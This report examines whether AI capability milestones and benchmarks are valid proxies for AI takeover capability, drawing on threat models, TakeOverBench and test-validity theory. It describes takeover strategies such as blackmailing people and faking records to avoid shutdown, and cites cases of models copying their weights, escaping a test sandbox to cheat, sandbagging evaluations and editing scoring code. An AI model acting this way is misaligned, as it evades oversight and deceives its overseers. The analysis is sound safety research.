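# Capability Milestones as Proxies for AI Takeover Capability

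## Takeover, capability and milestones: the background

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize power for themselves and humanity loses control of its future. Researchers disagree widely about how likely one is. The concerned camp gives an AI catastrophe a substantial probability this century, while the sceptical camp gives it a very low one. No takeover has happened, so both camps look for earlier signs.

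The usual proxies for AI takeover capability are milestones. A milestone is a publicly checkable event or score that shows an AI system can do some stated thing, such as finish a week's work alone or break into a company's network. AI developers and outside testers often report new ones. Their value as evidence of takeover capability is unclear, because a system that passes a milestone has gained a new ability but may or may not be closer to being able to disempower humans.

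### What takeover and disempowerment mean

Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), uses "takeover" for cases where AI systems disempower humanity by actively seizing power. This excludes two related risks. A group of people could use AI to seize power over everyone else, which would still leave some humans in charge. Or people could hand over so many jobs and decisions to AI that they lose their influence without anyone seizing it. The commentary *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, who argue that this second path is a substantial risk even if no AI system ever seeks power. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the gradual path "passive" loss of control. Takeover is the extreme case of what they call "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work against human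 oversight.

Bales distinguishes two senses of "power". Power *to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and it comes from resources such as money, computers, factories and know-how. Power *over* is the ability to get others to do what they would not otherwise have done. Gaining power over always means that someone else becomes subject to it, whereas gaining power to need not make anyone worse off. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich and can do more than before, and the patients who recover can also do more.

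Bales uses the distinction between *power to* and *power over* to show that one argument for human disempowerment fails. The argument is that capable AI systems will acquire power because it is useful for almost any goal, and that humans will therefore lose power because one party's gain is always another's loss. The first step concerns *power to*, but the second is true only of *power over*, so the conclusion does not follow.

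Bales then finds two versions of the argument that do work. In the first, AI systems might acquire power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off. The systems' abilities would have to fall within a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone, because systems that are too weak cannot control anyone, while very strong ones may not need human labour or be threatened by human anger. Force would also have to work better than trade, which is often not the case among human nations. In the second version, AI systems might take resources that people need without trying to control anybody. The size of the danger then depends on their goals. A system with a modest aim needs modest resources, whereas one whose goal has no natural stopping point might try to take everything. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if one grants all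 the assumptions, but that the arguments for those assumptions are so far speculative.

Disempowerment comes in several forms in his account. Domination is being under someone's illegitimate power. A basketball coach who directs willing players for their own good has power over them but does not dominate them. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a decent life, with food, shelter and company. Disenfranchisement happens to the species as a whole, when humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. People could be disenfranchised and still live comfortably, for instance if they kept the Earth while AI systems settled the rest of the galaxy.

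Takeover capability is the ability of one or more AI systems to gain lasting control over humanity's future against human resistance, whether or not they would try. In Bales's terms, it is roughly the ability to disenfranchise humanity by force or guile. Most milestones are evidence of "power to", meaning the ability to do things, rather than "power over" other people. An agent that earns money or runs copies of itself can do more than it could before, without necessarily reducing anyone else's power. A milestone may provide no evidence about whether the agent could also control people who resist.

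### Could they, would they, and would circumstances let them?

People arguing about takeover often conflate whether AI systems could take over, whether they would try, and whether circumstances would let them. Bengio and colleagues list three corresponding conditions for severe loss of control: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that gives the systems access and opportunity.

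A system's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do when it has the choice. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, shows that testers use separate benchmarks for each. RepliBench uses 86 tasks to measure whether models can copy themselves across computers. PropensityBench puts models in 5,874 scenarios to find out what they would do if they had dangerous tools.

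A model's capability and its tendency to misbehave can vary separately. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, notes that a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its user wants, because the user may be a criminal. Equally capable models can also behave differently. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in simulated situations that invited them to pursue harmful objectives and evade a monitor. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but GPT-5.2 misbehaved much less often. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking, treats loss of control as requiring both strong abilities and a tendency to use them, and distinguishes it from single acts of disobedience in a laboratory.

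Whether advanced systems would seek power is a large, separate debate. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) review the main argument that such systems would seek power, which they call "the Problem of Power-Seeking".

An AI's circumstances include everything people have or have not handed over to it. Bengio and colleagues single out how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. A model with an account at a cloud computing company can start new servers, but the same model answering customers' questions about refunds cannot. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes further and treats what humans cannot do as more important than what AIs can do.

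The third question is easy to miss when its answer is built into the word "capable". *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, includes the premise that if AI is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and tries to, it will succeed. That is true only if "capable" already takes the world's defences into account.

This report addresses the first question, whether AI systems could take over. The answer depends partly on circumstances, because the ability a takeover requires depends on how well people resist and how much control they have already given up. A workable approach is to ask what AI systems could do in roughly the circumstances that exist at the time. Motives matter here mainly where they distort the measurement of ability.

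### Why nobody can measure takeover capability directly

The only conclusive test of whether an AI system could take over would be an actual takeover. Huang and colleagues, writing about loss of control in general, say that people can fully observe it only after it has happened, when it may be too late to reverse. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* makes a similar point about motives. Finding out whether an AI system would refuse a real chance to seize control would require giving it one, and after a failure there is no second try. The same problem rules out testing a system's ability by letting it make a real attempt.

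Partial tests also have limits. CSIS notes that a safe test cannot faithfully reproduce military systems or a real crisis, and should not try to. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties that bear on loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. None had high external validity, the degree to which findings hold outside the experiment. The reviewers think responsible researchers may never be able to achieve it for the most dangerous properties. Such weak evidence is therefore poor grounds for reassurance, especially as the systems in the review date from mid-2025 or earlier.

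Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough for takeover, and at what level, so there is no agreed standard to test against. They also describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions. A low score may therefore mean that the model held back.

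So people use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. Doctors use cholesterol as a proxy for the risk of a heart attack, and they know how far to trust it because they have followed thousands of patients and counted the heart attacks. No such record exists for AI takeover, but people have built proxies for it anyway. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, by PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, presents a website that tracks AI progress on nine dangerous capabilities, and offers it as an answer to the question of how far off a takeover is.

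Huang and colleagues made the most careful attempt to check a proxy of this kind. They used 29 evaluation tasks to score each model separately on motive, capability and evasion of monitoring, then multiplied the three scores, so a very low score on any one pulls down the total. They compared these totals with how often the models completed a harmful objective undetected across 400 simulated cases. The correlation was high, at 0.84, but both measures come from tests, and nobody can check whether behaviour in the simulation predicts a real loss of control.

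### Agents, milestones and the uses people make of them

Most milestones concern AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. An agent makes a plan, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, looks at the result and adjusts. For example, a system that compares the prices of rented servers, rents one and installs software on it is acting as an agent, while a chatbot that only lists the prices is not.

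Four families of milestone matter most for takeover, because a system bent on it would plausibly need to work without people, survive their attempts to stop it, get past their locks and win some of them over. Milestones of autonomous work concern the length and difficulty of the jobs an agent can finish alone. An agent would pass one by taking on a software project that would occupy a skilled programmer for a week and handing back a program that works. Replication and resource acquisition are about agents that obtain money or computers and use them to keep themselves running. In one laboratory study that Bengio and colleagues describe, a model copied to new servers the code and weights that the researchers had presented as its own. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever has them has the model.)

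Cyber milestones concern breaking into computer systems. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Persuasion milestones concern changing what people believe or do. A typical one would be an experiment in which a conversation with a chatbot changes how people say they will vote, compared with a control group that talked to it about something else.

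Forecasters who want to use a milestone must turn it into a resolvable question. A question is resolvable if people with otherwise different views would agree, by a stated date and from a stated source, whether the answer is yes or no. "Will AI become dangerously good at hacking?" fails because people disagree about what counts as "dangerously good". "Will a government institute report before 2028 that an AI system took full control of a simulated company network, with no human help?" comes much closer, once the forecaster has named the institute and described the network. However, people care about the vague question, and every detail that makes it easier to score also ties it more closely to one particular test. Takeover itself also makes a poor forecasting question because, if it happened, there might be nobody in a position to score it.

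Developers use milestones as triggers for stronger safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has said those safeguards are needed. For example, a company might promise that once tests show its model can do most of an AI researcher's job, it will protect its weights against theft by foreign governments before training anything stronger. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, calls such promises "if-then commitments" and notes that they are compatible with a range of beliefs about AI progress. Someone who doubts that any model will reach the threshold can sign as readily as someone who expects it next year. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

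A threshold marks the point at which a company has decided to be more careful. It is a poor guide to how close takeover is because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, it is still hard to say at what level a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory.

### Two objections

People who disagree about how quickly AI will change the world may still expect the same capability milestones. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that it will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In 2025 the people behind these two widely read forecasts wrote a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of them had spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. Both sides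 thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI systems would outscore the best human experts on the leading tests of the day.

If so, the arrival of those scores can provide very little evidence for one view over the other. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose a milestone has a 95% chance of arriving by some date under the concerned view and a 90% chance under the sceptical view. Its arrival by then multiplies the odds in favour of the concerned view by 95/90, or about 1.06, so a reader who began with 50% confidence in that view should end at about 51%. A hundred milestones that everyone expected, and that all depend on the same general progress, may provide little more evidence than one.

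The other objection concerns the tests' construct validity, the degree to which they measure what they are said to measure. Narayanan, a computer scientist and one of the sceptics behind the joint essay, illustrates it with the bar exam, which AI can pass even though a lawyer's job isn't to answer bar exam questions all day. The gap between test and reality looks even wider for takeover. A test has a clear goal, working tools and fixed obstacles, and usually nobody fighting back. In the real world, opponents adapt, and a takeover would require much that computer skills can't provide. Propaganda, as CSIS remarks, still needs an audience. Even *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which calls for more of this testing, treats results on replication and resistance to shutdown as evidence about component abilities, not as evidence that current systems could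 cause a full loss of control. On this view, an AI system could pass every test in all four families and still have no more power over humanity than a very able employee has over a company that can dismiss them.

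## Which capabilities a takeover would need

A milestone is evidence about takeover only if it concerns an ability that a takeover would need. To work out which abilities those are, researchers write threat models, step-by-step accounts of how AI systems could come to do serious harm. A good threat model can show what follows from its assumptions or reveal an overlooked step, but it is theoretical evidence, and nobody can check it against a real takeover. Existing models also differ on basic points. In some, a takeover needs many different skills, while in others it needs ordinary skills in enormous quantity, or one skill that leads to all the rest. The value of any particular milestone depends on which of these is right.

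### Nine dangerous capabilities

The list of nine dangerous capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) is a common starting point. Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the paper. Most of the nine capabilities would help an AI system gain influence or threaten security. The list includes situational awareness mainly because a system that can recognise a test can behave well until the test is over.

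The list covers more than takeover. Shevlane and colleagues set the threshold for "extreme" risks at around tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and they include harm done by criminals using a model. A model could therefore have several of the nine dangerous capabilities and still be far from able to take over. They also acknowledge that the list is incomplete, and it omits generally useful skills such as browsing the web. The worst cases would combine several capabilities, but users, hired workers or other AI systems could supply those the model lacks.

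TakeOverBench, the tracking website that PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory launched in January 2026, links these capabilities to public tests and to takeover scenarios. The test for long-horizon planning comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own. The table shows the tests that TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page listed in April 2026, and how long each had gone without a new score.

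| Capability | What it covers | Test | Months without a new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting software flaws, then avoiding detection | CyBench | 6 |
| Deception | Keeping up believable lies, impersonating a person | none listed | – |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing beliefs, getting people to act against their inclinations | MakeMeSay | 13 |
| Political strategy | Planning to gain and use influence among many actors | ForecastBench | 7 |
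| Weapons acquisition | Getting hold of weapons or helping to build new ones | ChemBench (chemical), Virology Capability Test (biological) | 13 and 4 |
| Long-horizon planning | Carrying out plans of many dependent steps and adapting them | METR Horizon Benchmark | 4 |
| AI development | Building new AI systems or improving existing ones | MLE-bench | 4 |
| Situational awareness | Knowing that it is an AI model, and whether it is in training, testing or use | Situational Awareness Dataset | 4 |
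| Self-proliferation | Escaping, earning money, renting computers and running other AI systems on them | RepliBench | 13 |

Some of these tests are only loose proxies for the capabilities a takeover would need. In MakeMeSay, the model has to get an unsuspecting conversation partner to say a particular word. ForecastBench scores predictions. Good forecasting probably indicates political understanding, but a model could predict who will win an election without being able to determine the result.

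The two organisations behind TakeOverBench acknowledge gaps in the site. At its launch, nobody had run RepliBench on the newest models for almost a year. Academics have done little serious work on takeover threat models. Nobody knows at what level each capability becomes dangerous, and existing tests might not measure those levels reliably even if they were known. The missing danger levels are the biggest problem, because people will read the site as a countdown. For long-horizon planning, the organisations originally set 100% at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. After a reader objected, they moved the mark to 40 hours, an early guess at a warning level. This change alone cut every model's percentage to a fifth of its previous value.

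TakeOverBench's four scenarios require very different numbers of capabilities. Taking over with weapons of mass destruction requires seven of the nine, and taking over by persuasion requires six. Collusion among AI systems that already hold powerful positions requires three: long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy. The remaining scenario, in which an AI system improves itself beyond human control, requires only AI development, presumably because a system able to build much better AI would soon have the other eight capabilities or successors that did. If that is right, a single test of AI development matters more than all the other tests combined.

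### Winning by numbers

In the older case for takeover capability, an AI system is far cleverer than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of "cognitive superpowers" such as designing better AI, hacking software worldwide and inventing weapons that no army could resist. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 Cold Takes blog essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could take over without any of this.

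Karnofsky assumes an AI system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do. Such systems cost much more to train than to run. He uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to calculate that whoever trained the first one could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more cheaply, until their numbers and resources rivalled humanity's.

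Karnofsky accepts that people's ability to switch off servers would make a takeover harder for AI systems, but suggests how they might avoid being shut down. They could pay or blackmail people to rent property and servers in human names. They could also fake the records of the company that runs them, so that they seemed to be working for it. Although they have no bodies, they could operate robots and military equipment remotely, or get people to do physical work. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but points out that rebels in human civil wars often avoid hopeless early attacks and wait until they can act together.

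The argument has two weak points. The first is its premise that the copies coordinate against humanity. This is fair in an argument about ability, but coordinating in secret across many companies is itself a difficult skill, and none of the tests in the table measures it. The second is that an AI that is "human-level" at every remote job already has most of the nine capabilities, at the level of a competent professional. In this account, having many copies makes up for a lack of genius, but the copies still need that breadth of ability.

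If Karnofsky is right, test scores leave out an important factor, which is how many copies of a model can run at once. That number depends on data centres and the cost of computing, and it can grow tenfold while the model's score on every test stays the same.

### Precursors and self-sufficiency

Since the abilities needed for takeover itself seemed far off, METR chose in November 2025 to watch for two precursors that would make takeover much more plausible. The first is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise sets off a very rapid rise in AI abilities. The second is rogue replication, in which an AI system replicates autonomously despite people trying to stop it. The system would have to acquire and keep the resources it needs to run, and evade shutdown. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides replication into obtaining the model's weights, installing them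 on new computers, paying for those computers, and keeping access to them.

METR checked an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for the two precursors. A tenfold speed-up would require the AI to work with almost no supervision, because reading and correcting its code often takes people more than a tenth of the time they would have needed to write it. METR thought agents were too unreliable for that, because they could solve many hour-long programming problems and still make disastrous mistakes in stocking a vending machine. It judged rogue replication even less likely, because fraud investigators and the police would be working against the AI. Since both precursors were absent, METR concluded that the risk of takeover by OpenAI's agents over the following six months was very low as long as progress stayed on trend.

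Those six months are over, so the conclusion is no longer a reason to be reassured about current systems. METR also acknowledged that its reasoning was incomplete, because AI systems could sabotage work inside AI companies without either precursor and so weaken people's ability to prevent a takeover later.

Cotra, who now works at METR, has proposed watching for a much later milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. In January 2026, she defined this in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power plants they depend on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI systems that wanted to survive would have to reach this point before killing everyone, but not necessarily before taking control, since they might rule while people still did the physical work.

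AI self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as ability. If companies never let AI run their power plants, an AI population capable of sustaining itself might still fail once humans were gone. Cotra thinks this dependence on deployment makes self-sufficiency a better target, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that substantively disagrees with her about the future.

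In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divided progress toward AI self-sufficiency into three stages. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could make some progress in it with no humans at all, however slowly. Farming has not reached this stage, because tractors have multiplied what farmers produce but would stand still without them. A sector reaches "parity" when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed it up, as it already would in chess. Cotra applies the three stages to AI research and to AI production, meaning everything from chip factories to electricity, which gives six milestones. By the last one, every army is fully automated and takeover would be trivial for the AI systems, so it comes too late to be a useful warning. Adequacy is a poor milestone because it can pass unnoticed. Cotra thinks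 AI research may already have reached it without anybody noticing, because no company would hand its research to systems that could barely do it.

Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI, disagree about how soon AI could be self-sufficient. In their *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. Lee's reasons are mostly physical. He argues that robots have clumsy hands, break down and are expensive to repair, and that much of what chip-factory workers know isn't in any textbook. Cotra replies that the main obstacle is the robots' brains, which are improving.

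Cotra and Lee agree that the number of people an AI population needs will shrink long before it reaches zero. Cotra guesses that the number is now in the tens of millions. She argues that once it fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough. Lee doubts that the number could fall so low while robots still needed any human help, because the remaining jobs would be scattered across the world's mines, forests and telephone poles.

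Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defines an AI as takeover-capable once plausible action by human-controlled institutions, taken within a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. An AI running secretly on its developer's servers would not qualify if a government could still defeat it by forcing the company to tighten its security. The definition also covers cases where a group of people seizes power with the AI's help, which this report does not count as AI takeover. The definition is hard to apply because people will disagree about which interventions are plausible, and Greenblatt counts merely delaying a takeover as preventing it. Anyone using it to assess takeover capability has to judge how fast governments and companies could respond, as well as test the model.

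### Which components can be replaced

Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation gives the clearest argument that every component is necessary. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), he describes how his team looked for ways AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or global warming. They found that extinction would be very hard to cause, though not impossible. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He argues that an attempt would fail unless the AI had four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without humans.

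Vermeer's first requirement is a motive. The other three are abilities, and the last is close to Cotra's self-sufficiency. But his argument is about extinction, and a takeover is easier, as the Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025). Conquerors rarely kill everyone. By its figures, the bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, after which a country of nine million surrendered. The Observatory adds that an AI short of capable robots could hire people, perhaps with stolen money. The Rotterdam example shows that the requirements for extinction can't serve as the requirements for control. However, the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, so the example doesn't show that an AI could get into the same position.

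Any estimate of takeover capability depends heavily on whether all the components are necessary or can substitute for one another. Suppose, using invented figures, that a takeover involves five components and that each independently has a 90% chance of being present at the level needed. The chance that an AI system has the required capabilities is about 59% if all five are necessary, but over 99.9% if any one of them is enough.

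| How the components combine | Calculation | Chance that AI could take over |
|---|---|---|
| All five required, independent of one another | 0.9⁵ | 59% |
| Four required, and human helpers who are 90% likely to be available could replace the fifth | 0.9⁴ × (1 − 0.1²) | 65% |
| Two independent routes, each with its own five required components | 1 − (1 − 0.59)² | 83% |
| All five required, but they always arrive together | 0.9 | 90% |
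| Any one of the five is enough | 1 − 0.1⁵ | 99.999% |

People who agree about each component can therefore reach very different estimates of the overall risk. A sceptic can make almost anything look improbable by adding required steps and multiplying their probabilities, especially if the steps are correlated or the list omits other routes. Some writers call this the multiple-stage fallacy. People who are worried about takeover can make the opposite mistake by counting routes as independent when they share components. At least three of TakeOverBench's four scenarios need both situational awareness and long-horizon planning, so a system without those capabilities could not carry out any of the three.

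In current systems, the components are probably partly linked. The same general training improves many skills together, which is a reason to expect the components to arrive at around the same time. But METR's agents could program and could not stock a vending machine, which shows that the links are loose. Physical labour seems the easiest missing component to substitute for, because an AI could hire people to do it. Long-horizon planning seems much harder to replace, because an AI that left the planning to people would also give them much of the control.

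### Why a missing capability is more informative

If a component is necessary, finding it absent is more informative than finding it present. In the example of five independent, required components, a perfect test that shows one of them is present raises the chance that AI could take over from 59% to 66%. If the test shows it is absent, the chance falls to zero. Most milestones are announcements that something is present, so they are the weaker kind of evidence. METR's argument from its two precursors was of the stronger kind.

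The advantage depends on how reliably the test detects the component, though. If the test misses the component one time in five when the model has it, a failed test lowers the chance only from 59% to about 42%. Tests may miss abilities because of poor elicitation, which means that the prompting, tools and training used don't draw out a model's best performance. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had been available for many months before researchers found that asking it to reason step by step made it much more capable.

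The component must also be necessary. If an AI system can hire a person to do what it cannot, its inability is weak evidence that it could not take over. A failed test is therefore most reassuring when the ability is hard to replace and testers have tried hard to elicit it. Many published scores meet neither condition.

### From capability to power

All of these models focus on what AI systems can do. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this omits a step, because capability turns into power only through access, institutions and the actions of other people. They attribute humans' rule over the planet mainly to the tools humans have built up, and less to raw intelligence. They consider "superintelligence" an incoherent idea once one separates what a system can do from the power it has.

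*Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the essay, identifies a diagram of two causal chains as central to the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor see the step from capability to power as the place where people can act. They reject the view that a more capable AI more or less automatically becomes more powerful, leaving only the problem of controlling it. An AI that can work out exactly how to bring down an electricity grid still needs access to the grid's controls. The grid's operators can limit each program to the access its job requires, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that cut it off automatically. They can also use their own AI to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI in such ways.

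The concerned camp has two replies. The first is that progress will overcome these limits. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, predicts that within two to ten years AI systems will begin to improve themselves in a loop, and will eventually be able to do what Narayanan and Kapoor think they cannot. This is a forecast, and a reader who doubts that the loop will happen has no reason to accept the conclusion drawn from it.

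The second reply does not depend on such a jump. Customers want agents with access, because an agent that cannot open files, spend money or send messages is not worth much. Karnofsky expects companies to put AI systems throughout the economy, and eventually in charge of robots and weapons, because doing so is profitable. If so, people will give AI systems much of the access that a takeover needs, and the systems will not have to seize it. Karnofsky also doubts that defenders equipped with AI would help. They balance the attackers only if their AI systems stay on the human side, and he is imagining a world in which AI systems everywhere cooperate with one another.

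This second reply is better, but anyone who makes it concedes a good deal to Narayanan and Kapoor. If power comes from access that people grant, a rising test score is weak evidence of growing power unless people are also granting more access. Researchers can observe that access directly, for example by counting the decisions that people let AI systems make without approval. Cotra's proposal to map how many humans the AI supply chain needs, and track the number over time, would be another such measure.

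### The threshold nobody can locate

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the most pessimistic members of the concerned camp, doubt that anyone can tell from a list of capabilities how close AI is to being dangerous. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* (2025), part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that steady progress can lead to sudden changes. For example, adding a little uranium to a pile raises the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if that average is just below one but runs away if it is just above one, even though the underlying physics is the same.

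Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar happened with intelligence. The human brain evolved in small steps and has largely the same parts as a chimpanzee's, though it is three or four times the size, yet only humans have been to the moon. Nobody knows which change made the difference. It may have been language, or many factors that each had to become good enough before the combination worked. AI systems could likewise be ahead of humans in most respects but held back by a single weakness, such as poor long-term memory. They conclude that nobody can look at a current model and tell how close it is to the critical point.

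The chimpanzee comparison is only one case, and evolution did not select for the ability to reach the moon, whereas AI companies test for particular abilities and work on the ones that are missing. METR also found, up to 2025, that agents improved fairly smoothly and usually did worse in the real world than on tests, which is evidence against a threshold. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect smooth scores before a threshold, so METR's record cannot settle the matter. Their claim also makes it harder to use milestones to show that takeover is near, because if nobody knows where the threshold is, passing another milestone does not show how far away it is. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this because their case for alarm does not depend on thresholds. It requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass humans, whether quickly or slowly.

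## What a test result can show about power in the world

Narayanan objects that passing the bar exam isn't the same as doing a lawyer's job. This measurement problem is older than AI. Psychologists also had to defend scores on tests of intelligence or anxiety as evidence of something nobody can observe directly. Their theory of validity helps show where inferring takeover capability from a milestone is well supported and where it isn't.

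### When there is nothing to check a test against

The simplest way to validate a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, an independent measure of what the tester wants to know. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, give the example of an employer who tests workers with blocks. The scores are useful if they predict something about the job, even though the employer doesn't care about blocks. A test that correlates with such a criterion has criterion validity.

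Nobody can validate a takeover test this way, because there has been no takeover to serve as the criterion. Smaller abilities have the same problem. Uuk and colleagues left criterion validity out of their review of loss-of-control studies because no established standard exists for strategic deception or any other property they examined. Researchers can use a substitute criterion, as Huang and colleagues did when they compared test scores with behaviour in simulated cases, but the substitute may be no better than the test. Cronbach and Meehl argue that if several tests of rigidity agree with a psychiatrist's ratings, this shows only that the tests and the psychiatrist all pick up some common factor.

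For attributes without an adequate criterion, they proposed construct validation. The researcher sets out a theory of the attribute, uses it to predict what the score should and should not correlate with, and checks. Suppose a test score correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, but not with the students' career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

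This method can greatly improve a crude measurement. People first trusted mercury because it expanded when things felt hotter, and they now trust a thermometer over their skin. Takeover research has no equivalent of touch to check its tests against. A current model surely has more takeover capability than one from 2019, but almost any test would rank those two correctly, so the comparison can't show which tests are good.

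Construct validation also depends on accepting the theory behind the test. If one person counts repressed hostility as "aggressiveness" and another counts only open assault, the same evidence can convince the first that a test measures aggressiveness and the second that it does not. The two camps differ in the same way. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that power comes largely from access will not accept a hacking score as a measure of takeover capability, however well it correlates with other hacking scores.

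Later theorists asked whether a particular use of a test is valid, rather than whether the test itself is. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, combined content, criteria and the consequences of using a score in a single inquiry. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, divided the reasoning from a performance to a decision into separate inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, illustrate the change with the blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it raises many false alarms and treatment often doesn't help, but it remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Similarly, a high score for self-replication could justify securing a company's servers but still be weak evidence that takeover is close.

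### How well researchers have validated AI benchmarks

By these standards, most AI benchmarks have weak support. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. One example in the review is a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its numbers are chosen to be easy to work with, so a model's score would not predict how it handles large ones.

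The papers in that review date from 2018 to 2024, and tests of agents may have improved since. However, the audit *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that agent safety benchmarks rank models in conflicting orders. It checked the benchmarks against outside measures, but none of these measures estimates harm in actual deployment.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) observe in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that AI researchers tend to build tests for a vague concept without first spelling out what the concept covers. MakeMeSay looks like an example, because its measure of "persuasion" leaves out whether the person's beliefs or loyalties changed.

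Several benchmarks can agree without measuring the same specific ability, because larger models do better at nearly everything. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) analysed a large set of public scores with the statistical method that psychologists use to find the abilities behind people's test results. It found one dominant factor, which largely reflected model size. A correlation between a hacking test and a replication test may therefore show only that both scores rise with general ability. Researchers also need to know what the scores do not correlate with, which is the kind of evidence that ruled out academic ambition in the anxiety example. Kearns got better predictions on unseen tests by treating size separately, so researchers can at least partly correct for it.

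### Four claims behind one test result

Suppose a government institute reports that an AI agent took full control of a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts, with no human help. Anyone who cites this as evidence that takeover is closer relies on four claims: that the score is right, that it holds for similar tasks, that it holds outside the laboratory, and that the ability would let an AI gain power despite opposition. These follow Kane's inferences, as Cook and Hatala explain them, except that his last one goes from performance to a decision, while the last one here must go from capability to power.

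Some of the eight successes may not be real. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online blogs or changed the evaluation code to report success. The two failures could also be scoring errors. A bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for agents, made Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was. The claim that the results are real is the easiest of the four to check, because testers can read the agent's logs.

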